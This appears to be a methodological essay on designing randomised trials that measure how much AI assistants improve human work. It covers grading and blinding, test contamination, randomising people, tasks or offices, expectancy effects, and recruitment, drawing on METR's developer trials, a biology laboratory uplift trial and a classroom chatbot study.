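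Asking participants how much time AI saved them doesn't solve these problems. A trainee would have to guess how long the accounts would have taken her without AI, which nobody observed. If AI makes the work less tiring, she may also think it took less time than it did.

In the biology trial, participants' opinions were a poor guide to their performance. The AI arm made faster progress in cell culture, yet the two arms gave similar ratings of their own effort, frustration and performance. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think that it helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

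Participants may also misjudge why AI failed to help them. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave an AI assistant to 41 players in a 24-hour hacking contest. The players complained of flawed reasoning and code that didn't work. But the best of 12 autonomous agent set-ups, working on the same challenges, would have come second overall, and judging by the chat logs, the main obstacle was the players' own vague prompts. All 41 players had AI, so the study can't be used to estimate uplift.

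### Grading written work

AI-written reports are often long, orderly and confident, and a grader may reward those qualities even if the content is no better. Suppose a report can earn ten marks for the errors it identifies, five for clarity and five for thoroughness. Both arms identify the same errors and get six marks for them, but the AI arm gets nine marks for clarity and thoroughness combined, while the control arm gets five. The trial then shows an uplift of four marks, although the AI arm found no more errors than the control arm.

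If the firm sends these reports to clients, clearer writing is a real benefit, but it should be scored separately from accuracy. A word limit for both arms helps keep the two separate, as does a marking scheme that lists the correct findings and deducts marks for false ones. Adjusting the scores for length afterwards is riskier, because length is partly an effect of AI and the extra text may contain useful findings.

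Graders should not know which arm a piece of work came from, because they may look harder for mistakes in work they believe is AI-written, or expect it to be better. Hong and colleagues gave each participant a secret code for submitting samples and a separate nickname, such as "Wise Wolf", for daily use. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples but took no part in study design, scoring or analysis. Samples from both arms were mixed and sent for assessment in batches, so graders could not infer the arm from the timing. Instruments measured most of the results.

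Blinding is harder with essays and reports because the style may reveal which pieces came from the AI arm. Researchers can test the blinding by asking graders to guess which arm each piece came from. With two arms of equal size, random guesses would be right about half the time, so a rate of 80% suggests that graders can recognise AI-assisted work. Graders might also guess this well because the AI arm's work is plainly better and they expected it to be.

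People who meet the participants can also influence results, for example by hinting at answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, the staff who collected data could not see the answers, except those to two tests that were already public, and received no results until collection ended.

At least two people should grade a sample of the work independently. The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because two graders who pass nearly everyone will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

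κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two graders each pass 90% of reports, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 86% then gives a kappa of only 0.22. If each passes half the reports, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 86% gives a kappa of 0.72.

Random grading mistakes make uplift look smaller. Suppose the true success rates are 30% in the control arm and 50% in the AI arm. If graders wrongly fail 10% of successful trainees and wrongly pass 10% of the others, the measured rates will be 34% and 50%, and the measured effect shrinks from 20 points to 16. Each grader should mark work from both arms, so that a strict grader doesn't lower the scores in only one of them. High agreement between graders, as measured by kappa, doesn't prove that the marks are right, since two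 graders can agree because they both like fluent prose.

### Tests that a model may have seen

If a test and its answers were online when a developer trained its model, the model may reproduce the answers instead of solving the problems. The trial would then overstate how much AI helps with new problems. The trial can also understate this benefit, because control participants with a search engine may find the same answers.

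To avoid published exercises, Tang and colleagues wrote 17 new challenges with a security firm's help. It takes less work to change the names and numbers in an old test and check whether the model's own score falls.

Trials are harder to compare when each uses new tasks. Several experts in the Paskov interviews wanted shared libraries of standard tasks, which would also save each team the work of writing its own. Later models may learn published tasks, though, so a library would probably need to keep some tasks private and replace the others regularly.

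### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues divided their eight-week trial with 153 novices into 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks were micropipetting (measuring small volumes of liquid), RNA quantification, and a core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked. They didn't have to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. The trial therefore measured separate laboratory skills, and Hong and colleagues warn against drawing broader conclusions.

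The primary outcome was success in all three core tasks, and each task also had a milestone for partial progress.

| Outcome | Success, AI arm | Success, control arm | Milestone, AI arm | Milestone, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 75.3% | 64.5% |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
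| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 18.2% | 9.2% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so success rates on the primary outcome were close to zero. The team had expected 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without.

Cell culture had a success rate in the useful range and provides the best evidence of uplift. Counting everyone, people in the AI arm went an average of 33.3 days before succeeding, compared with 39.3 in the control arm (p = 0.02). The difference in success rates was less certain, with a p-value of 0.059 from a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give roughly 0.1.

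The results for the other tasks are harder to separate from one another. Participants chose what to work on, but they had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Part of the AI arm's lead in virus production may therefore come from more of its participants being allowed to try.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in participants' skill and pulls each task's estimate towards the average. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

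For the core sequence, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model borrows information from the tasks in which the AI arm did better. That is reasonable if AI helps to a similar extent with each task, but the transcripts give some reason to doubt that it does. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, whereas for cloning the AI models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies.

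The team also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting work to full success. The AI arm was ahead on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. This resembles the onboarding uplift in the RAND trial and suggests that AI helped people get started and get further. But the 21 leads are not independent evidence, since anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has normally passed the first three. The first step in each task was also recorded from participants' own reports that they had started. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people progress is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

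Hong and colleagues planned these analyses at different times. They pre-registered the primary outcome before the trial began, and they also pre-registered the milestones. They pre-specified the success rates for the four later tasks and, as exploratory analyses, the time comparisons. The full analysis plan dates from after the trial started but before the analysts knew who was in which arm. The team added the pooled estimate afterwards, and the step-by-step analysis was exploratory, so both are better treated as reasons for another trial than as confirmation that AI helped.

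The team also changed several thresholds. On the second day, after few participants had passed the micropipetting test, it added an easier standard for moving on. Before anyone submitted a cloning sample, it cut the required amount of DNA to a fifth of the original, to match what the supplied kits could produce. After the trial, but before unblinding, it cut the required amount of virus to a fifth, because participants had received only small volumes of material.

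Because the team made these changes while blind to the assignments, it could not choose thresholds to favour one arm. The new thresholds were still inconsistent with each other. In virus production, 14 people in the AI arm met the lowered standard for success, but only ten reached the milestone meant to mark partial progress, which used a different measurement. A team that has to change a threshold this late should report the results under both the old and the new one.

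## Deciding whether to randomise people, tasks or groups

So far, the researchers in the accounting trial have assigned each trainee to work with or without AI. They could instead give every trainee several sets of accounts and toss a coin for each set to decide whether the trainee uses AI, or they could assign whole offices. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to choose the unit of randomisation based on how one assignment can affect another result.

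| What researchers randomise | When it suits | What it assumes | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Many participants, or tasks that teach lasting skills | People in different arms don't help each other | Control participants repeat the AI's phrases or mistakes |
| Tasks within a person | Few participants, each with many similar tasks | Using AI on one task doesn't change work on the next | The effect changes from early tasks to late ones, or people drop more tasks in one arm |
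| Classes, teams or offices | People who work side by side | Little contact between groups | The result depends on one or two groups |
| Start dates (a phased roll-out) | An employer who can't give everyone the tool at once | Groups behave normally while they wait | Results in waiting groups shift just before their turn |

### Randomising people

Randomising people is the simplest design, and for some tasks it is the only workable one. In the eight-week biology trial by Hong and colleagues, a novice who had learned cell culture with a chatbot would still have had that skill when trying again without one. But people differ greatly in ability, so a trial needs many of them before the differences average out.

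Stratification can help balance the arms of a small trial. Suppose 20 trainees join a pilot and eight of them have worked in an accounts office. If researchers pick ten of the 20 at random for the AI arm, there is about a one in six chance that at least six of the eight end up in the same arm. In a stratified trial, researchers randomise the experienced trainees and the others separately, assigning half of each group to each arm, so each arm gets four of the eight. This makes the result more precise if experience predicts success. Researchers should stratify by only one or two characteristics, because each extra one multiplies the number of groups, and some soon contain only one person.

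Alternating assignment is not random. If every second trainee to arrive gets the AI assistant, whoever admits them knows what the next one will get and can ask a promising trainee to wait for a place in the preferred arm. Alternating by time can also bias the comparison. If a firm allows AI every other week, its fortnightly payroll may always fall in the AI weeks. Even randomising people in pairs lets anyone who knows the first assignment work out the second. Researchers should draw up a random list in advance and hide each assignment until the participant has joined. Testing the arms for imbalance is worthwhile after alternating assignment, because a large imbalance may mean that somebody steered people between them.

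### Randomising tasks within a person

If each participant does some tasks with AI and some without, researchers can compare her with herself, and her general ability no longer matters. Suppose 20 trainees each do ten sets of accounts. Average times differ between trainees with a standard deviation (σ_p) of 30 minutes, and one trainee's times differ between sets with a standard deviation (σ_t) of another 30 minutes. With *N* trainees and *k* sets each, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error in the estimated effect, is:

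People randomised: √[4(σ_p² + σ_t²/k) / N] = √[4(900 + 90) / 20] ≈ 14 minutes

Tasks randomised: √[4σ_t² / (Nk)] = √[4 × 900 / 200] ≈ 4 minutes

A team that randomised people would need 220 trainees to match the precision this team gets from 20. This assumes that AI saves everyone the same amount of time. If it doesn't, the smaller error applies only to these 20 trainees, who may not be typical trainees.

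Task order can also affect the results. If everyone works with AI first, practice will improve their later results without AI, and tiredness will worsen them. Randomising the order spreads both effects across the arms, but it does not remove carry-over, where using AI on one task changes how someone does a later task without it.

Suppose each trainee does two sets of accounts, one with AI and one without, and a coin toss decides which comes first. On the first set, 50% succeed with AI and 30% without. The trainees then swap. On the second set, 50% again succeed with AI, but 40% succeed without it, because they learned where to look while using the assistant on the first set. Over both sets, the success rate without AI is 35%, so the apparent uplift is 15 percentage points instead of 20.

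Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing the uplift on the first set (20 points) with the uplift on the second (10 points), but they need many participants to distinguish such a gap from chance. The first set alone is a trial that randomises people, so its estimate is free of carry-over but less precise. Carry-over can also make AI look better than it is, if people come to depend on the assistant and do worse without it than they did before.

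### METR's trial with experienced programmers

The best-known trial to randomise tasks is reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years.

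Each developer listed real issues, which are jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The developer then forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. After these forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed on each issue. METR first used blocked randomisation to make the estimate more precise, but dropped it after 25 issues because the developers' lists were too short.

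The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average issue took two hours. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They were free to ignore AI, so the trial estimated the effect of being allowed to use it. In a sample of screen recordings, developers did not use AI on about 16% of the issues where it was allowed, and they used it on three of the 54 issues where it was not allowed.

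The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Instead, issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The 19% comes from a regression:

log T_i = α + β·AI_i + δ·log F_i + ε_i

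T_i is the time that issue *i* took, AI_i is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F_i is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε_i is the variation the other terms don't explain. The proportional change in time is exp(β) − 1 = 0.19, a slowdown of 19%. The developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the assignment could not influence the forecasts, which were a reasonable guide to how hard each issue was. By chance, the issues in the AI arm were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 in the other arm. A plain comparison of average times, which ignores this difference, gives a slowdown of 34%.

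### Objections to METR's trial

In *Are developers finally out of a job*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) argues that the trial breaks the assumption that only an issue's own assignment affects how long it takes. Developers chose the order in which they worked. A developer who has used a new tool eight times will be quicker with it the ninth time, and one who has done several issues in a row may be tired.

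Recht also dislikes calling the study a randomised controlled trial, since no group of people went without AI. This objection is mostly about terminology, because the control arm consists of issues rather than people. He would have preferred a bare summary of the average times and their spread, but that would have shown a larger slowdown of 34%, so METR's regression did not create the result. His doubts about the margin of error are more important. Most of the other methods that Becker and colleagues tried gave similar intervals, but one that allowed for chance in the choice of developers as well as issues gave a somewhat wider one. This matters because the reported interval starts at 2%, so a small widening could make it include zero.

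Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor, so many may still have been learning to use it during the trial. METR found a similar slowdown after excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed issues for each developer, and no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. The one developer initially known to have more experience than that was faster with AI. But a second developer, who was slower with AI, later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including him lowers the estimated speedup among experienced users from roughly 25% to about zero. These results are decent evidence that the developers would not have caught up within a few weeks, but two people are too few to tell what hundreds of hours of practice would do.

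A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter suggests that the developers didn't improve because getting good results from a coding assistant can take preparation, such as writing standing instructions about the project, and a developer who is timing each issue has little reason to stop and do that. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it points to a limit of randomising single tasks. If preparation helps with many later tasks, such a trial will count the preparation time against one task and miss much of the benefit. A trial that gave some developers AI for several months and others none would capture both.

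**Choice of tasks.** Developers chose which issues to submit before randomisation, so their choices could not make one arm systematically easier than the other. But the result applies only to the kinds of issue they submitted. METR asked them to split anything longer than two hours, and one developer said that his issues came from the small end of his usual work. Becker and colleagues consider the effect of this unclear, since small, well-defined issues suit both AI and experts. The problem can get worse as people come to rely on AI. In a later METR trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

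Choices made after randomisation are more dangerous because they can bias the comparison. Abandoning hard issues only when AI was not allowed would do this, just as dropout does. In METR's trial, developers failed to finish seven issues without AI and six with it, and the slowdown with AI was 21% among developers who left none unfinished. Developers also deliberately dropped another 24 issues, most often because the issue proved too hard. They told METR that the ban on AI was not the reason, and METR reached the same conclusion after reviewing the dropped issues.

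METR's trial was less protected against bias from the order in which developers did their issues. Developers received their assignments in batches and could pick what to do next. If they did the issues without AI in the morning, when they were fresh, and the AI issues in the afternoon, AI would appear to slow them down. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues say they can't rule it out. A future trial could wait until a developer has chosen an issue and is about to start before revealing whether AI is allowed. Developers then couldn't choose an issue based on whether AI was allowed for it, although learning would still carry over from one issue to the next.

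These objections make the size of the slowdown uncertain, but they don't readily explain how a real time saving of 24% could be measured as a 19% slowdown. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, with the tools available then. The participants knew their code unusually well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The result therefore isn't an estimate for current coding agents or for programmers in general.

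### Randomising classes, teams or offices

When people work side by side, randomising individuals risks spillover, because a pupil without a chatbot can look at her neighbour's screen. If each whole class or office is assigned to one arm, most of this contact is between people in the same arm.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised whole maths classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It covered nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes. Some classes practised with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some used a tutor version that gave hints but not the answer, and the control classes practised without AI. Students later took a test on the same topic without AI.

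During practice, students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than the control arm, and students with the tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On the test, students from the plain chatbot arm scored 17% worse than the control arm, while those from the tutor arm did about as well as the control arm. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the plain chatbot as a crutch.

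This result also shows the risk of carry-over. Each student could instead have practised with the chatbot on some days and without it on others. If the chatbot days left students less able to work alone, their scores on the other days would have fallen, and the chatbot would have looked more useful than it was. The loss was on a topic they had just practised, so it might not have spread to new topics, but researchers would have struggled to check this without classes that never had the chatbot.

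A trial that randomises classes needs more students than one that randomises individuals, because students in a class share a teacher and often resemble each other. With only a few classes, one excellent teacher can determine the result. Researchers can check for this by leaving out one class at a time and seeing whether the effect changes much. They should also enrol students before anyone knows which classes will get AI. Otherwise, some students may join because their class has AI, and sign-up rates will differ between the arms.

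Contact between groups can still cause spillover, for instance when friends from different classes compare notes at lunch. A team can measure spillover by randomising twice. In the accounting trial, researchers could first choose at random which offices get AI, then which trainees in those offices get it. If tips from colleagues again raise the success rate without AI from 30% to 35%, researchers can measure that increase of 5 percentage points by comparing trainees without AI in the two kinds of office. They can still measure the full uplift of 20 points by comparing trainees who have AI with trainees in the offices without it.

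### Phased roll-outs

A firm that plans to give everyone an AI tool may lack the staff to install it and train people everywhere at once. It can then introduce the tool to offices in a random order and use those still waiting as the control arm, which is called a stepped-wedge design. Staff may also accept this design more easily because nobody goes without the tool permanently. The order has to be random because, if the keenest offices go first, their enthusiasm will look like an effect of AI.

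Most of the data with AI come late in a phased roll-out, and most of the data without it come early. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of AI from anything else that changes over time. Suppose a firm has 12 offices and no office has AI in the first month. Three offices, chosen at random, start using it in each of the next four months. AI raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Trainees are also gaining experience, which raises their success rate without AI by 4 points a month:

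| Month | Offices with AI | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% | – |
| 2 | 3 | 34% | 54% |
| 3 | 6 | 38% | 58% |
| 4 | 9 | 42% | 62% |
| 5 | 12 | – | 66% |

Averaged over all office-months, the success rate is 62% with AI and 34% without, an apparent uplift of 28 points. Comparing offices within the same month gives the correct uplift of 20 points. The fifth month adds nothing to that comparison because every office has AI by then.

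The design also assumes that offices behave normally while they wait. Staff who know they will get the assistant next month may put off difficult accounts until then, or buy their own subscriptions early. Researchers can look for sudden changes in the month or two before each office starts. They should also check whether the effect grows the longer an office has had the tool. If it does, the average uplift depends on how long the trial runs, and a single figure won't show the difference between the first month and the fourth.

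Model updates make long roll-outs harder to interpret. If the provider releases a better model in month four, the early offices will have used two models and the last offices only one. A phased roll-out is therefore best for measuring the effect of adopting an AI service, including its updates. A short trial in which everyone starts on the same day is better for measuring the effect of one model.

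### When participants know they have AI

In nearly all these trials, participants know whether they have AI, and their beliefs about it can change how well they perform. This is called an expectancy effect. A trainee with the assistant may persist longer because she expects to succeed, while one without it may feel disadvantaged and give up early.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) studied these beliefs with a sham AI. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, people solved word puzzles, and in some conditions the researchers led them to believe that an adaptive AI was supporting them. There was no AI, and the difficulty never changed. People expected to do better when they believed they had AI support, and they still believed it had helped after finishing the puzzles. Higher expectations also correlated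 with more solved puzzles, but this is weak evidence that belief improved performance, because people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect to do well.

Beliefs can change how people work as well as how much they achieve. LMU's *Use of AI* describes a later sham experiment in which participants took more risks when they thought AI was helping them. In the accounting trial, participants with that belief might check the assistant's work less carefully, which would lower the success rate. Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* reports that Robin Welsch, who worked on the puzzle experiments, concluded from another study that much research in the field may have been skewed in AI's favour. The bias need not always favour AI, though. The developers in METR's trial expected AI to save them time but took longer with it, so a simple placebo effect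 can't explain the slowdown.

The developers' expectations may still have contributed to the slowdown. Several said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. Becker and colleagues report in the text that this had no clear effect, but they write in a caption that developers who experimented with AI or used it as much as possible slowed down more than those who used it normally.

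Whether researchers should try to remove expectancy effects depends on the estimand. A firm's staff will know that they have the assistant, so any extra confidence it gives them is part of the benefit to the firm, at least until the novelty wears off. A trial meant to show how much the assistant's answers help has to separate their effect from that of believing one has help, and researchers could do this by adding an arm with a sham assistant. If trainees succeed 30% of the time with no assistant, 35% with the sham and 50% with the real one, then belief accounts for 5 points of the uplift and the assistant's answers for 15.

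This works for a system that supposedly adjusts things in the background, as in the puzzle experiments. It is much harder with a chatbot, because people soon notice that its answers are useless, and a chatbot good enough to be convincing provides some real help. The deception also needs ethical approval, and researchers need to explain it to participants afterwards. Blinding participants is easier when the trial compares two AI systems, since everyone can use the same screen without knowing which model is behind it.

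When participants must know which arm they are in, researchers can still limit what they are led to expect. Recruitment material should not promise that AI will help, and staff should give both arms equal time and encouragement. Researchers can measure how much the assignment changes expectations by asking participants how well they expect to do before and after they learn it. Randomising whole offices may also help, because participants in the control arm then don't work beside people who have the tool.

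Blinding the graders prevents their opinions of AI from affecting the scores. Blinding the analysts, by labelling the arms A and B until they have settled the exclusions and the statistical model, stops them from making those choices to favour the result they want. Neither kind of blinding changes what participants do. If a control trainee gives up after an hour because she thinks the trial is unfair, she has still failed to find the errors, and a blinded grader will correctly record that.

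Blinding is also impossible for some measurements. Anyone who labels screen recordings can see whether the developer is using AI, and an analyst can identify the AI arm from a column of chat messages. METR's main measure was the time reported by developers, who knew whether AI was allowed. Becker and colleagues checked these reports against the length of the screen recordings, which gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times on the same issues. This is good evidence that the developers did not misreport their times in favour of one arm. The check can't show whether they would have worked differently without knowing which issues allowed AI.

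## Recruiting participants, including those who will not work without AI

The accounting trial measures how an AI assistant affects the performance of the trainees who take part. The firm paying for the trial may want to know how the assistant would affect all its accountants, including qualified ones and those too busy to volunteer. Before advertising for participants, researchers should define the target population, which is the group the result is supposed to apply to. "Second-year trainees at firms with more than 50 staff" is a usable definition, but "accountants" is too vague.

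Researchers should also record how many people they invited, how many agreed and why the others refused. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts mostly recruited participants through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. An online post about an AI experiment will probably attract people who already like AI, and researchers may have no way to detect this except through a record of refusals.

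### Judging a stand-in

Sometimes researchers can't recruit the target population. One expert told Paskov and colleagues about a legal study that used law students because practising lawyers charge too much. A team studying misuse can't recruit criminals, so it has to use novices or professionals who mean no harm.

Stand-in participants can perform much worse than the target population and still give an accurate estimate of uplift. If law students score 20 points lower than lawyers both with AI and without it, the uplift is the same for both groups. The estimate is misleading when stand-ins differ from the target population in a way that changes how much AI helps.

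| Stand-in | Skill | Motives | Resources | Likely error in the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students for lawyers | Know less law and catch fewer AI mistakes | Have no client or licence to lose | Lack a law firm's databases, templates and colleagues | Too high if AI mainly supplies missing knowledge, too low if its mistakes are common |
| Biology novices for malicious actors | Resemble untrained actors but not trained ones | Have less reason to persist and nothing to hide | Get a laboratory and supplies from the researchers | Too low if determined people would get more out of AI, unclear for trained actors |
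| Security professionals for criminals | Know more than most beginners | Don't fear arrest and attack the target they are given | Have a few hours and no accomplices | Too low for beginners on easy tasks, too high for gangs that already have good tools |

Some evidence suggests that AI helps less skilled people more. In RAND's hacking trial, the estimated gain from AI on the easiest attack chain was larger for novices than for technical participants. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. They conclude that AI narrowed the productivity gap between people with more and less education, although education still affected how well people used it. If legal work follows the same pattern, a trial with students will overstate what lawyers gain. But if the assistant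 often invents court cases, the trial could understate what lawyers gain, because they are more likely than students to notice.

The effect of participants' motivation is harder to judge because it can bias the result in either direction. Paid participants without AI may give up on a problem that a determined criminal would research for weeks, which makes uplift look too large. Participants with AI may give up after the chatbot's first bad answer, which makes uplift look too small. Researchers can at least record how long people in each arm kept trying and why they stopped.

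If the trial includes members of every relevant group, researchers can weight the groups to match the target population:

τ_target = Σ w_g τ_g

Here τ_g is the uplift in group *g* and w_g is that group's share of the target population. Suppose the assistant raises the success rate by 20 points among trainees and 6 points among qualified accountants, and a firm employs three qualified accountants for every trainee. Uplift across the firm is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 6 = 9.5 points, less than half the uplift we would measure in a trial with only trainees.

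Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the trial. A team that relies on law students should try to pay a dozen practising lawyers to take part as well. That is too few to estimate the lawyers' uplift, but enough to reveal obvious differences in how the two groups use the assistant.

### Paying participants

Participants paid a flat fee have little reason to try hard. A bonus for success brings their effort closer to that of people whose income depends on the work, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. An expert in the Paskov interviews expected more cheating in these studies than in drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug.

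Suppose the accounting trial pays $200 for finding every error. A control trainee who secretly uses a chatbot raises her chance of success from 30% to 50%, so cheating earns her an average of $40. The team could offer a separate $100 for following the rules, which she loses if caught. If half of cheats are caught, cheating costs her an average of $50, more than the $40 it earns. Several of the experts favoured rewarding compliance in some such way over relying on monitoring alone.

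A prize for the best performers in the whole trial is a bad idea, because control participants know they are competing against people with AI and may stop trying. Separate prizes for each arm avoid this, though a participant with AI then loses nothing by helping a friend in the control arm. Hourly pay gives participants little reason to cheat, but in a trial that measures time, people who finish early earn less.

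### METR's second trial

By late 2025, METR was struggling to find developers who would work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the follow-up to METR's early-2025 trial, which had found that developers worked more slowly with AI. The new trial began in August 2025 and again randomised tasks from the developers' own projects.

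The trial had 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new recruits, with a median of ten years' experience. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Many of the new recruits' projects were smaller or less mature than those in the first trial. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

Returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and they account for chance but not for the people and tasks that never entered the trial. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

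Participants had to agree to work without AI on about half of the tasks they submitted, and a growing share of developers refused. One developer from the original trial felt torn between helping with the research and continuing to use AI. People who disliked AI didn't have this reason to refuse, since they could ignore it even when it was allowed. The trial therefore probably lost mainly developers who expected AI to help them a lot.

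The 30% to 50% of developers who held back tasks probably held back the ones where AI would have saved the most time. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task when AI was not allowed, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people abandon the slowest of these, the average time without AI falls, and AI appears to save less time than it does.

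As in the first trial, only the abandoned tasks can make the comparison unfair. When people refuse to take part or withhold tasks, the trial leaves out much of the work where people expect AI to help most, so its result applies to a narrower range of work.

### How a real effect disappears

At a hypothetical software firm, tasks take an average of 100 minutes without AI. AI would cut that to 60 minutes for the quarter of programmers who refuse to join a trial, and to 80 minutes for those who join.

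The programmers who join hold back 40% of their tasks, which take 100 minutes without AI and 65 with it. AI cuts the average time on the tasks they submit only from 100 minutes to 90. One in five submitted tasks is long, taking 200 minutes without AI and 180 with it, and programmers abandon half of these long tasks when AI is not allowed.

| Tasks included | Average without AI | Average with AI | Apparent time saving |
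|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at the firm | 100 minutes | 75 minutes | 25% |
| All tasks of programmers who join | 100 minutes | 80 minutes | 20% |
| Tasks they submit | 100 minutes | 90 minutes | 10% |
| Tasks they finish | 89 minutes | 90 minutes | −1% |

Withholding tasks halves the measured effect, from 20% to 10%, and abandoning tasks brings it close to zero, even though AI would save a quarter of everyone's time at this firm.

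METR thinks its selection problems were less severe than this, because they seem to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks. It considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true time saving. This depends on developers being roughly right about where AI helps, and in the early-2025 trial they wrongly expected AI to speed them up. Some of the withheld tasks may have been more pleasant with AI but not faster. Still, if a developer expects a task to take two hours with AI and 20 without, AI could save a lot of time even if that estimate is badly wrong. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but its data can't show the size.

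Two other problems could have biased the estimate in either direction. Some developers said the quality of their work differed between the conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. Others found it hard to time the tasks they did with AI agents. The pay cut came as coding agents were spreading, so METR can't tell how much each contributed to the refusals. Its interviews and surveys suggest that rising expectations of AI were the main cause.

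A future trial could measure some of this selection. Before deciding which tasks to submit, each developer would list every task planned for the next month and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Researchers could then compare the forecasts for submitted and withheld tasks. They should also report what share of tasks developers finished in each condition, which they need to calculate bounds on the effect of the missing data.

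### Making a trial easier to join

METR's post lists several alternative designs. Each solves part of the problem, usually at the cost of answering a narrower question.

Higher pay is the obvious remedy, but it may not be enough. If tasks average two hours, as they did in the early-2025 trial, 800 tasks cost $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month. Some said they would give up more than their entire estimated wage, so no realistic fee is likely to recruit them. METR calls this evidence weak, partly because the question was hypothetical and an AI model estimated the salaries.

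Employers may be harder to persuade than their staff. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount. These answers are also hypothetical, and they come from a company that sells such agents. But a manager who believed them would be unlikely to release a team for a long trial without AI, however much the trial paid.

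A team could measure how pay affects the trial's result by randomising the hourly rate it offers. If people recruited at $150 an hour show a larger time saving than people recruited at $50, the lower rate was missing developers whom AI helps more. The comparison needs many participants, and it can't measure AI's effect on people who would refuse both rates.

A programmer who won't give up AI for three months may do so for a day, and researchers can supervise a short, intensive trial more closely. But a one-day trial can't include the 20-hour tasks on which an agent might save the most time, so it can end up excluding the same work that developers withheld from METR.

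Setting everyone a fixed task prevents participants from choosing easy or AI-friendly work, but researchers can still choose such work for them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) criticises laboratory studies for generally using a single task that suits AI, even though most jobs also include work that AI may not help with. A fixed task could therefore overstate the benefit, whereas METR's design probably understated it. Fixed tasks also don't prevent people from refusing to join because they might have to work without AI.

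METR has since piloted a fixed task in which everyone has AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

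This design removes the main reason for refusing, but it measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, not the gain from AI. Researchers could combine several such trials, each comparing a new model with its predecessor, but errors would accumulate from one trial to the next, and the first trial would still need people working without AI. The pilot also covered only one task, and METR publishes notes of this kind with less review than its main research.

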